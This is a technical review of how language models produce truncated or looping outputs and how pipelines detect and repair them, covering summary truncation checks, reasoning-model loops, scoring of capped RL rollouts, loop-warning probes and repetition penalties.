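Comparing lengths is less useful for summaries than for translations, because a summary's proper length depends on what its reader needs. Three sentences can be right for one page or for fifty. A minimum length would therefore catch only extreme cuts, unless the prompt had specified a length. A maximum is more useful, since a summary should not be longer than its source. Li and Liu's synthetic inputs with amounts had a median of 38 tokens, so a summary that looped until it reached a cap of 128 tokens was more than three times as long as a typical source. Comparing lengths would have caught those loops without any analysis of the text.

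End punctuation is easy to check, and most cuts fall inside a sentence, as seven of eight did in Alyosify and colleagues' audit. But Banerjee and colleagues found that some summaries written by Reddit users have no final full stop, and summaries from models trained on them did not lose more comparisons when they ended mid-sentence. Full stops were so rare in the *New York Times* abstracts used by Paulus and colleagues that the researchers split sentences at semicolons. On such data, checking for a final full stop would flag nearly every healthy summary.

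A full stop can also follow a broken sentence. Paulus and colleagues trained one model to maximize ROUGE, and it wrote fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has." This model had the highest ROUGE-1 score on one news dataset, but human readers rated its summaries the least readable. When another version of ROUGE was the target, nearly all summaries ran to the maximum length, and many ended abruptly.

The finish reason is the best evidence that an output reached the token cap, and it works whatever the text looks like. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of Markdown formatting, used it to exclude 503 of 4,179 outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These included loops as well as long answers. The study excluded no GPT-4o outputs under the same settings.

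A finish reason is useful only if the pipeline stores it. The data behind *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of financial questions, originally had no finish reasons, so nobody could tell how many answers the models had left unfinished, and the researchers had to run models again. They also found that their own script had saved only the first 200 to 500 characters of each answer, depending on the model. Of 4,128 answers, 554 were exactly at the limit. A finish reason would not have revealed this, because the script cut the text after the model had finished. Counting how many outputs share the same maximum length, as van Strien did with scanned pages, can find both answers the model left unfinished and answers the script cut.

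A summary can also be incomplete when the model stops by itself. The unfinished summaries in Banerjee and colleagues' work ended this way. The answers that Alyosify and colleagues cut short did too, because their rule made the model pick an end token. In both cases the finish reason would indicate a normal ending.

### Looking for the end of the source

If a summary follows the order of its source, a truncated version will lack the material from the end of the source. A program could therefore check whether names, numbers or decisions from the last fifth of the source appear in the summary.

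Flagging summaries that leave out the end of the source would raise many false alarms on news, where the main facts come first. See and colleagues got better scores when they gave their model only the first 400 tokens of each article instead of the first 800, and an article's first three sentences scored higher than their best model's summary. The check is more useful for meetings and medical consultations, where decisions often come late, and for summaries that replace an AI agent's history.

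A judge model may not notice that a summary has left something out, even when asked to check. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models received a document and a shortened copy and did poorly at naming the deleted parts, although simple programs could solve the task. Those programs would not help with summaries, which reword their source. Newer models may do better, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same problem in medical notes. In its main example, a judge model approved a note both before and after the researchers deleted a critical examination finding.

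A more specific check worked better. It searched the note for facts taken from the consultation transcript and correctly identified the missing finding, but it missed the deletion when the note's conclusion still mentioned the finding. The same method could be used to check for truncation by searching the summary for facts from the last part of the source. It would need a rule for which facts matter, since a good summary omits most of them.

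It may be easier to add some structure to the summary. The prompt can ask the model to finish with a fixed line, such as "End of summary", which a program then looks for and removes. The line will usually be missing if the model reaches the cap, if it stops in the middle of a sentence, or if a storage script cuts off the end of the summary. Some models will omit the line after a good summary, but a retry takes little compute for such a short text.

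## Loops and cut-off answers in reasoning-model training

Reasoning models write much longer texts than summarizers, often tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer. This reasoning becomes training data in two ways. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate reasoning traces that a larger model (the teacher) wrote. In reinforcement learning, a model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and learns from the scores a program gives them.

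Reasoning-model training produces far too much text for anyone to read. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training method from ByteDance and university partners that used 512 problems per round, with 16 rollouts per problem and a cap of 20,480 tokens per rollout. Each round therefore produced 8,192 rollouts and up to 168 million tokens.

Developers also turn rollouts into examples for later training. According to *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, the company used rules to select rollouts, such as long ones that passed all hidden tests without tool errors, and fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on them. Over three rounds, the share of real software issues the model fixed on its first attempt rose from 30% to 43%. Automated selection can therefore work well, but tests only run the finished code, so a rollout with pages of repetition in its reasoning can still pass.

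### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested nine open models on 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a cap of 30,000 tokens, and counted an answer as looping if any 30-gram occurred at least 20 times.

They chose this strict definition after trying looser ones. The table shows the share of answers flagged at temperature 0:

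| Model | A 30-gram occurs 20 times | A 10-gram occurs 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

Nearly all the answers that only the looser rule had flagged proved healthy when read. Many mathematical answers reuse a long expression ten times. A corpus builder who applied the looser rule to the QwQ-32B answers would discard about half of them, almost all unnecessarily.

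All nine models looped at temperature 0 and looped less as the temperature rose. Larger models in a family looped less than smaller ones, and most models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Ordinary chat versions of some of the same models hardly looped. Pipis and colleagues suspect that reasoning traces encourage loops because they contain so much restating and backtracking.

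Unlike the other models, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text," so an output can be degenerate even when its answer is correct.

### Why a student loops more than its teacher

At temperature 0, the two OpenThinker3 models looped on 30% and 10% of answers, while QwQ-32B, the teacher that generated their training traces, looped on 4%. A student that matched its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that the extra loops come from errors in what the students learned. The students are also much smaller than the teacher, so the comparison does not show that distillation itself causes looping.

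On a problem about pairing twelve letters into six words, the student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck restating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the trace just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to look for key insights into the problem. GPT-5 found such insights in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

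To isolate the causes, they trained small models from scratch on an artificial puzzle. In the puzzle, a start point leads to a hub, five paths lead out from the hub, and the goal is at the end of one path. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and has to write a walk from start to goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

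Every step is easy to learn except the one at the hub, where the model must identify which of the five paths leads to the goal. If it cannot, it splits the remaining 0.7 probability evenly, giving each path 0.14, while the jump back keeps its probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding then picks the jump back every time, and the walk alternates between start and hub. In general, if the easy step has probability *p* and the model cannot distinguish between *n* harder options, each of those gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 0.3, three paths are enough to make the jump back the most probable choice.

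The trained model behaved much as this calculation predicts. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in 5.5% of attempts, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. Shorter paths made the right choice at the hub easier to learn, and the loops almost disappeared. Pipis and colleagues call this cause risk aversion. In a real trace, the jump back corresponds to restating a known fact, and the right path corresponds to the next step of a proof.

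A higher temperature broke the loops but did not correct the model's probabilities. In a version where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, and 72% of them succeeded within the allowed length. Similarly, among the open models, the students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

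The second cause can produce loops even without a hard choice. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks picked a path at random and returned to the start after each wrong one, so the correct probability for every path was 0.2. The model learned these probabilities with small errors that persisted between visits to the hub. The option it ranked first at one visit was also first at the next 80% of the time. Under greedy decoding, this slight preference sent the model down the same wrong path repeatedly, and only 44% of walks reached the goal. At every higher temperature tested, about 99% did.

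Changing the training data also prevented this loop. When the researchers made already visited paths slightly less likely in the training walks, every greedy walk reached the goal without repeating a path. Teacher traces that avoid retrying a failed approach might similarly help real models avoid loops.

They also tested the effect of a few looping training examples by replacing 0.1% of the walks with endless trips between start and hub. Once the trained model had begun to loop, the probability of another jump back rose towards 1, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. Even rare loops that get past a corpus filter might therefore make it harder for a trained model to escape its own loops, although a small puzzle cannot show how large the effect is in a real model. The figures given here are corrected ones, because a data-handling error distorted the first published results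 for the puzzle.

### Arguments that repeat in new words

A model can also repeat its reasoning in different words. In another trace that Pipis and colleagues describe, the model repeatedly made the same mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started again. A few such rounds in varying words would contain no 30-gram that occurs 20 times.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found that repetition of content comes before exact repetition. They recorded a model's internal state for each sentence of a looping trace and sorted the states into 200 groups, so that sentences with similar content tended to fall into the same group. The trace began cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed in wording. An n-gram or compression check has little to detect at that stage. A later section covers alarms that use the internal states.

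In the stage before a loop, unusually many sentences began with words such as "But" and "Wait", often to introduce another attempt at a problem the model could not solve.

To measure how often models loop, Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, looped on about 5% with reasoning switched on. Loops that repeated digits occurred in every type of model, even at temperature 1, while loops that repeated statements occurred mostly in reasoning models.

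Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Separating Duan and colleagues' figures for statement loops and digit loops reduces the disagreement. In the distilled Qwen models, the rate of statement loops fell from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 14 billion and 36% at 32 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 10% to 5% and then 4% as model size increased. Digit loops showed no such decline, and in the Qwen3 family they became more common with size, so the decline in statement loops is not visible in the combined rate.

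They also found no link between looping and distillation, and their evidence for this is stronger. A distilled 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek looped on 15% of the problems, about half the rate of the same-sized Qwen3-8B, so distillation can evidently produce a model fairly resistant to loops.

### Scoring an attempt that ran out of space

Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score a rollout that reaches the cap. Many methods compare a group of rollouts of the same problem. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, a guide to the company's open training software prime-rl, gives the simplest version, in which a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group. Training makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

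Suppose a model attempts a problem four times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Attempt A is right, and B and C are wrong. The reasoning in D is sound, but the output reaches the length cap just before the answer.

| Attempt | D scored as wrong | D allowed to finish | D left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| B: wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
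| C: wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.33 |
| D: sound, but cut off | −0.25 | +0.50 | none |

If the program scores D as wrong, training discourages D's sound reasoning as much as the mistakes in B and C. It also rewards A too much and penalizes B and C too little. The damage can be greater when D is longer than the other answers. If D has 20,000 tokens, the others have 5,000 each, and every token counts equally, D contains two thirds of the tokens that training makes less probable.

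Cutting off long answers affects hard problems most because their correct solutions tend to be long. If three sound attempts are cut off and one lucky guess finishes, the guess gets an advantage of +0.75 and the model learns to guess. If all four attempts are cut off, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

*DAPO* initially penalized every truncated rollout, then excluded these rollouts from the training update, a method it calls overlong filtering. Its model's AIME score rose from 30% to 36% after the change. The filter checks only whether a rollout reached the length cap, so it removes the penalty for loops as well as for sound reasoning that was cut off.

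They later added a gradual length penalty, and the score rose from 38% to 41%. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens gets a reward of 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Beyond that length, the penalty subtracts a steadily growing amount, which reaches 1 at the cap of 20,480 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5, and one that just fits under the cap gets 0. The model learns to finish sooner, but a long correct answer still scores better than a wrong one. A loop that runs to the cap gets −2, the lowest possible reward, unless the filter removes it first.

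Meta's *CWM* used a similar penalty, but the length at which correct answers to mathematics and coding problems began to lose reward rose from about 8,000 tokens to 64,000 over 10,000 training steps. A correct answer of 36,000 tokens therefore earned 0 at first and 1 later. However, any answer without the tag that closes the reasoning received −1, the same as a wrong answer, so reasoning that ran out of space still counted as a mistake.

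*VL Norm* (2025) reports that neither overlong filtering nor the gradual penalty improved results for a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. Filtering led to the longest answers, probably because nothing discouraged length. The gradual penalty led to the shortest, which left the model less room to explore. Filtering is probably more useful when many of the truncated rollouts contain sound reasoning than when most of them are loops.

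A repetition check could distinguish loops from cut-off answers, as it does for scanned pages that reach the length cap. The program could then leave out truncated rollouts that do not repeat and penalize those that do.

### Halting a loop during generation

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a rule that ends loops before they reach the cap. Complex prompts had caused very long, repetitive rollouts, which produced updates large enough to make training unstable. Searching for identical text did not work because the loops varied, so the software instead stops a rollout once 3,000 consecutive tokens have each had a probability above 0.99.

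Under this rule, a loop that settles at token 5,000 would end near token 8,000 instead of running to MiniMax's initial cap of 40,000 tokens. The rule should also catch numbered loops such as the 41 entries for Volans, because the next number is as predictable as the rest of the line. Normal text will rarely contain such a long run of near-certain tokens, though copying a long file might produce one.

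Random sampling can delay the rule, because each unlikely draw restarts the count even if the loop then resumes. If each token in a loop has probability 0.999, the chance of 3,000 in a row without an unlikely draw is 5%, compared with 74% if each has probability 0.9999. The rule will also miss arguments that repeat in new words, because the probability of the most likely next token drops at each "But" or "Wait".

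MiniMax said it aimed to end loops early "rather than penalize the already repetitive text". A halted rollout has no final answer, so an ordinary scoring program would mark it wrong. But the penalty would apply to a few thousand looped tokens instead of tens of thousands, so the model would learn less from the loop itself.

A separate problem is how much a long rollout should count. If a program averages the loss over each rollout before combining them, a token in a 20,000-token loop has one twentieth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. *DAPO* reports that this penalized repetition and gibberish too weakly, and that answers grew longer in an unhealthy way. It therefore gives every token equal weight.

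MiniMax also weighted tokens equally. When it raised the cap in stages from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, wrong rollouts grew longer faster than correct ones and reached the cap first. Most of the training signal for the last part of an output was therefore negative, and the ends of outputs turned into garbled text. MiniMax responded by stopping loops early, combining the two ways of weighting and limiting the size of updates. A recent version of Prime Intellect's guide offers another option, which gives each problem's group of rollouts the same total weight so that problems with long rollouts do not dominate training.

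### Filters for repetition and gibberish

Garbled text has high perplexity, so a rule that looks for near-certain tokens cannot detect it. Prime-rl has separate filters for repetition and gibberish, which run on finished rollouts. By default, the software only records which rollouts were flagged, but users can choose to drop them instead. In June 2026, *feat(orchestrator): add penalize action for gibberish/repetition filters* (anravich13-cloud, 2026) proposed a third option, which caps a flagged rollout's reward at −1 before the software calculates the group average.

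How the software treats a looping rollout determines what the model learns from it. Suppose three rollouts have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and the third is a loop. Their advantages are +1/3, +1/3 and −2/3. The proposed penalty lowers the loop's reward to −1, which doubles all three advantages. If the software drops the loop instead, the model learns nothing from it.

The default is riskier when a looped rollout contains the right answer, as some Phi-4 outputs did. If the scoring program accepts the answer, training reinforces the entire rollout, including the loop. The proposed penalty would change that rollout's reward from 1 to −1. But if every rollout in a group gets the same penalty, all their advantages are zero and the model again learns nothing from them.

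The proposal was still open in June, and Prime Intellect's guide, published by September, mentions neither filter, so the current software may differ.

The proposal also does not define gibberish. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) gives one definition, which flags a token if it is rare and the model gave it a probability more than e² (about 7.4) times lower than that of a random pick from the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the threshold is about 1 in 946,000.

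The ZAYA1 team found this test useful for monitoring but too imprecise for setting rewards to zero or excluding text from training. In one flagged trace, the reasoning was coherent until the sampler drew a random Tibetan token. At the flagged positions, the three most probable tokens typically had about 70% of the probability between them, and the sampler had drawn one of the many very unlikely tokens that made up the rest. Penalizing such a rollout would discourage thousands of sound tokens because of one unlucky draw, so there is good reason to record flags before acting on them.

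### Retraining the token that starts a loop

A reward applies to a whole rollout, but a loop may start at a single token. Antidoom, a method that Liquid AI published in July 2026, changes the model's choice at that token. The software first collects answers to difficult prompts at low temperature. It detects a loop when a passage repeats at least four times and the repetition covers at least 60 characters. It then marks the first token of the first repeat as rejected and keeps up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's other probable choices at that position.

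Training then makes the alternatives more probable and the rejected token less probable, while a constraint keeps the probabilities of all other tokens close to their earlier values. Cardoso and colleagues used direct preference optimization on scanned pages, which compares complete answers instead of single tokens. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common tokens at the start of a loop were "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Healthy reasoning needs these words too, so the company limited their share of the training examples.

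Liquid AI reports that after the training, the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding fell from 22.9% to 1% and its test scores rose markedly. Because the training examples contain no new mathematics or code, the company attributes the higher scores to the model reaching answers it could already produce. After the training, both models scored best near temperature 0 and worse near 1. This supports Pipis and colleagues' view of temperature as a stopgap, and suggests that high temperatures help reasoning models partly by suppressing loops.

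Longer training with this method tended to damage the models and often created new loops, so Liquid AI stops once the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of examples. Removing one set of loops can also expose others that start with different tokens, which may need another round of training.

Lazaridis and colleagues found that a model can stop looping and still reach the cap, so a loop rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of answers finish. The higher test scores suggest that Antidoom helps many answers finish. But it finds its training examples by searching for repeated text, so it has no examples of a model repeating a failed argument in new words.

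## Alarms that watch the model while it writes

Training reduces loops but doesn't eliminate them, and checks on saved text catch the rest only after the server has generated thousands of useless tokens. A monitor that runs during generation can catch them sooner. At each token, it calculates a score from the text so far or the model's internal state and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

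*Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a November 2026 study by researchers in Zurich, distinguishes three tasks for such a monitor. Classification assigns one label to a finished response. Detection raises an alarm once a loop has begun. Early warning raises an alarm before the loop begins, while there is still time to steer the model away from it. The researchers' test method, PREWARN, measures each task separately.

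They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, medicine and general instructions. A response counted as looping only if the loop ran to the cap.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the capped responses and quoted the onset of each loop, the place where it began. The researchers then checked every capped response in the test sets. They agreed with 97% to 99% of the judge's loop verdicts but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of those cases, depending on the model. An onset marked too late makes detecting a loop that has already started look like early warning, and in ten Apertus responses the judge had marked the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late.

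The onset here is the first token of the first copy, before anything has repeated. If it were the first token of the second copy, every alarm would seem to come earlier.

### Why the usual score misleads

Researchers usually compare monitors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen looping response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A response's score is the highest score among its tokens.

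A useless alarm can therefore have an excellent AUROC. The researchers tested a rule that scores the last token of a capped response 1 and every other token 0. Its AUROC was above 0.998 on all three models, and on two of them it beat every probe (a small classifier that uses the model's internal state). But the rule raises an alarm only when the token budget is used up, typically about 3,000 to 3,700 tokens after the onset.

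Even random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses are longer. If a looping response has 4,096 tokens and a healthy one has 500, and every token gets a random score, the highest of the 4,596 scores falls in the looping response 89% of the time.

The researchers also altered the scores of three probes without changing the highest score in any response. When they shuffled the scores within each response, at least 95% of first alarms came before the onset, compared with at most 2% when they kept only the highest score. The AUROC was the same in both cases.

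Hospital alarms have a similar problem. The Zurich team cites a 2024 study in which Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues evaluated a commercial model that predicts sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, but 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 for those made before clinicians had started to respond.

PREWARN instead fixes the false-alarm rate in advance. On a separate set of responses, the researchers found the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm. They then used the same threshold in the test and compared each response's first alarm with the onset.

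### Text, confidence and internal activity

The monitors used three kinds of evidence. Text rules measured repetition, for example by scoring how repetitive the most recent tokens were. Confidence rules measured how certain the model had been over the last few hundred tokens. Probes used activations, the numbers that a layer of the model produces for each token. The probes were trained with both the loop and the last 256 tokens before it began labelled as positive, so that they would react early.

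The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop, and the median distance from the onset in tokens, counting only loops that raised an alarm:

| Monitor | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 25%, 985 after | 34%, 632 after | 17%, 1,254 after |
| Token-cap rule | 0%, 3,276 after | 0%, 2,958 after | 0%, 3,688 after |
| Repetition score of recent text | 30%, 148 after | 36%, 231 after | 20%, 192 after |
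| Confidence over recent text | 11%, 536 after | 12%, 964 after | 8%, 496 after |
| Simple probe | 66%, 172 before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| Adapted probe | 72%, 232 before | 58%, 182 before | 39%, 44 after |

Random alarms caught only about a third of the loops, and the confidence rule caught 84% of Llama's. The other figures all cover at least 93% of the loops.

The text and confidence rules detect loops well, but they give advance warning only slightly more often than random alarms. There is no repetition to measure until the first copy is complete, and the model's confidence rises only as it starts to repeat itself. The probes did better on Apertus and Llama, where the simple probe flagged more and more tokens as the loop approached. On Mistral, it flagged tokens more often only after the loop had begun, so there may be no usable signal before then.

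The probes may partly be measuring response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe that detected long responses would also seem to predict loops.

The simple probe uses activations that the model computes anyway. The adapted probe adds small trained changes to the layers below it, and because the original model has to stay unchanged, the server must run those layers a second time. The adapted probe flagged many more tokens than the simple probe, but it gave advance warning of only slightly more loops on Apertus and no more on Llama.

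Early warning adds little if the operator only wants to stop the loop. A text rule that reacts 148 tokens into a typical Apertus loop of 3,276 tokens still avoids 95% of the waste. Blecher and colleagues settled for detecting loops in Nougat, their model for scientific papers. During generation, their variance test used only the last 200 tokens and half the normal threshold, and the program ran the full test after the output ended. A warning is more useful when the pipeline can prevent the loop.

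### Prompts the probes had not seen

The researchers kept two sources of prompts, programming contests and medical questions, out of training. On these prompts, the simple probe still detected nearly all the loops, but the share of alarms that came before the loop began fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The median alarm came after the onset on all three models.

Some of this drop may come from the threshold. Healthy responses to the new prompts set off the simple probe only 0.3% of the time, below the 5% limit, so the old threshold was stricter than necessary. Recalibrating on healthy responses from the new source might recover some of the warnings.

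The adapted probes did better on average, but their results varied widely. On Llama, the adapted probe warned before 95% of the loops in programming answers but only 2% of those in medical answers. On Mistral, the results differed so much between three training runs that the 73% average means little. An operator who wants warnings therefore needs to test a probe on the pipeline's own prompts.

### How many alarms are false

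A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but healthy responses are far more common than loops. If a share *p* of responses loop, the monitor catches a share *r* of the loops, and a share *f* of healthy responses raise an alarm, then:

share of alarms that are false = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + rp]

The Apertus test set had 116 loops in about 3,650 responses. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a monitor would raise about 177 false alarms on the roughly 3,534 healthy responses. Even if it caught all 116 loops, 60% of its alarms (177 of 293) would be false.

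The share of useful alarms is lower if only those raised before the loop count. The simple probe's actual false-alarm rate on this set was 5.6%, which gives about 198 false alarms in addition to the 116 correct ones. Only 76 of the correct alarms came before the loop, so about one alarm in four gave early warning.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how common loops are. These figures assume that the monitor catches every loop:

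| Share of responses that loop | False alarms at a 5% rate | False alarms at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.6% (Mistral) | 35% | 10% |
| 3.2% (Apertus) | 60% | 23% |
| 0.2% (Apertus, new prompts) | 96% | 83% |

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also makes early alarms less common. When the researchers lowered the limit on false alarms to 1%, the simple probe's share of early alarms fell from 66% to 43% on Apertus and from 59% to 18% on Llama. The median alarm then came 38 tokens after the loop began on Apertus and 250 tokens after on Llama. For an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, the probe therefore mostly detects loops that have already started.

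A response that loops for a while and then ends by itself counts as healthy in this study, so some of the alarms counted as false correctly detected a loop.

Earlier studies reported longer warnings with more false alarms. Duan and colleagues also built an alarm from the internal states they recorded for each sentence of a model's reasoning, and tested it on equal numbers of looping and healthy responses. According to *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, the alarm warned before 64% to 76% of loops, with lead times of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens and false-alarm rates of 24% to 34%. If an alarm catches 70% of loops and goes off on 30% of healthy responses, 30% of its alarms would be false on such a test set, but 93% would be false at Apertus's loop rate. The two studies also define the start of a loop differently, so their lead times are not directly comparable.

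How much a false alarm matters depends on what the pipeline does with flagged responses. If it discards them, a 5% false-alarm rate means losing 5% of the good responses. If it regenerates them, the same rate adds at most about 5% to the computation spent on good responses.

### The detector built into vLLM

vLLM, the server program that lacks Whisper's special checks, has a general repetition detector. It is off by default and has three settings: the shortest pattern to look for, the longest pattern, and how many times in a row the pattern must occur. When the end of the output meets these conditions, vLLM ends the response.

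Suppose a detector looks for patterns of 1 to 20 tokens that occur 10 times in a row. A repeating 15-token sentence would trigger it after 150 tokens, so stopping there would prevent almost all of a long loop. But ten dashes in a row in a normal table would also trigger it if the tokenizer uses one token per dash. Raising the minimum pattern length to 5 tokens would help only with rows of fewer than 50 dashes, because 50 dashes are ten copies of a five-dash pattern.

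vLLM's code compares the last tokens with each earlier copy and rejects the match at the first difference, so it would miss the constellation list, whose numbers change.

It would also miss a repeated 300-token paragraph, which is longer than the 20-token limit. Raising that limit to 300 would catch the paragraph, but only after ten copies, or 3,000 tokens. Requiring only three copies would catch it sooner, but the same number applies to short patterns, so ordinary lists and tables would raise more false alarms.

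Stopping the response saves computation but leaves a broken output, with ten copies of a sentence and no ending. The pipeline still has to record the output as a failure and handle it.

### Going back to where the loop began

The simplest repair is to start again, as olmOCR and Whisper do at a higher temperature, but this discards any good text before the loop. Another option is to keep that text and restart from where the loop began.

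In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model, found the start of each loop and changed only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates. The model then continued from the changed text. The share of texts that looped fell from 5.9% to 0.7% with random sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding.

Lee and colleagues say this correction is impossible at runtime, because finding the onset requires tokens the model has not yet written. That is true when the model reaches the onset, but a server could let the loop run until a text rule detects it, then delete everything back to the onset and try different tokens. This would waste a few hundred tokens, but in an automated pipeline no reader would have seen the deleted text.

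*Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to reasoning models. It uses the model's last layer to classify each chunk of reasoning as repetitive or not, with an accuracy of about 90% to 94% on one model. After two long repetitive chunks in a row, or five short ones, it stops the model, which then continues from a shortened trace.

Going back and sampling a different token is less likely to help when the model loops because it lacks the next fact. If it is listing constellations and can't produce another correct name, it may start another loop or output a made-up one.

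Lee and colleagues used their finding for training instead. They studied pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller and cheaper to run. Pruning can greatly increase looping even when the usual accuracy scores hardly change. In their tests with random sampling, the loop rate rose from 5.9% to 12.4% or 15.4%, depending on which parts they removed. With greedy decoding, it rose from 26.6% to about 63%.

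The risk of entering a loop is separate from the risk of staying in it. The probability of a loop lasting n steps is at most the probability of entering it times rⁿ, where r is the highest probability of staying in the loop at any step. Over 100 steps, rⁿ is 0.37 if r is 0.99, and 0.13 if r is 0.98. Lowering r from 0.99 to 0.98 therefore cuts the upper bound by almost two thirds, while halving the chance of entering a loop only halves it.

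FOCUS addresses the first risk and RePAIR the second. FOCUS trains the pruned model to imitate the original, with extra weight where the original was confident, so that the pruned model assigns less probability to unlikely tokens. RePAIR takes pairs of continuations from the point where a loop began and trains the pruned model to prefer the original model's healthy continuation to its own looped one. On Wikipedia texts, the loop rate of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B was 7.3% after ordinary imitation training and 0.57% with both methods. Its perplexity on normal text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.1.

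Like RePAIR, Liquid AI's Antidoom trains on the start of a loop, but it changes a single token there instead of comparing whole continuations. Neither helps an operator who uses a model through a commercial service and cannot retrain it.

### Removing the loop from the model's memory

A server stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. When a model gets stuck in a loop, the cache fills with copies that keep the loop going. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deletes these copies while the model is still writing, to try to break the loop.

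LoopGuard looks for three signs of a loop in recent text:

- fewer than 20% of the last 256 tokens are distinct
- the text compresses to less than 12% of its size
- the model has given its top choice a probability above 0.9 for several tokens in a row

It acts when two of the three signs are present and a further test shows that the repetition persists. It then removes the repeated part from the cache and keeps the first 32 tokens, some of the recent text, and a sparse sample of the older text.

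On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs without the guard and in 1.3% to 2.7% with it. Timing mattered a great deal, since 79.8% of runs still looped when Xu and colleagues pruned the cache constantly, and 35.4% did when they relied on the confidence sign alone.

These results probably overstate how well LoopGuard works. A run counted as a loop only if it had few distinct tokens, compressed well and came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token cap. The first two conditions use the same thresholds as LoopGuard's alarm, and a run that looped for 1,000 tokens and then stopped would not count. LoopGuard intervened almost five times per response on average, so many of the "fixed" outputs may still contain several stretches of repeated text. Xu and colleagues do not report whether the data the models extracted from these prompts was correct, but they found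 that LoopGuard did not reduce accuracy on a separate set of questions about long documents.

### What repetition penalties do to healthy text

A repetition penalty needs no alarm to trigger it because it is active from the first token. Of the versions in vLLM, the presence penalty lowers the score of any token that has already appeared in the output, and the frequency penalty lowers it more each time the token appears. The setting called repetition penalty also counts tokens in the prompt, so it can discourage a model from copying names or figures from a source document.

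Chen and Wang explain why many penalties fail to end a loop. Subtracting a fixed penalty of 3 from the looping token's logit raises the probability at which top-p sampling locks from 0.9 to only 0.9945, but after 200 copies, the typical token in a loop had a probability of at least 0.997 in all eleven models they tested. A fixed penalty therefore often only delays locking. In ten of the models, a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% of the test passages locked.

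A frequency penalty that keeps growing will eventually break the loop. In ten models, none of the passages stayed locked in a loop when the penalty counted the whole text, but 56% to 99% did when it counted only the last 64 tokens. But counting the whole text also keeps raising the penalty for commas and words like "the".

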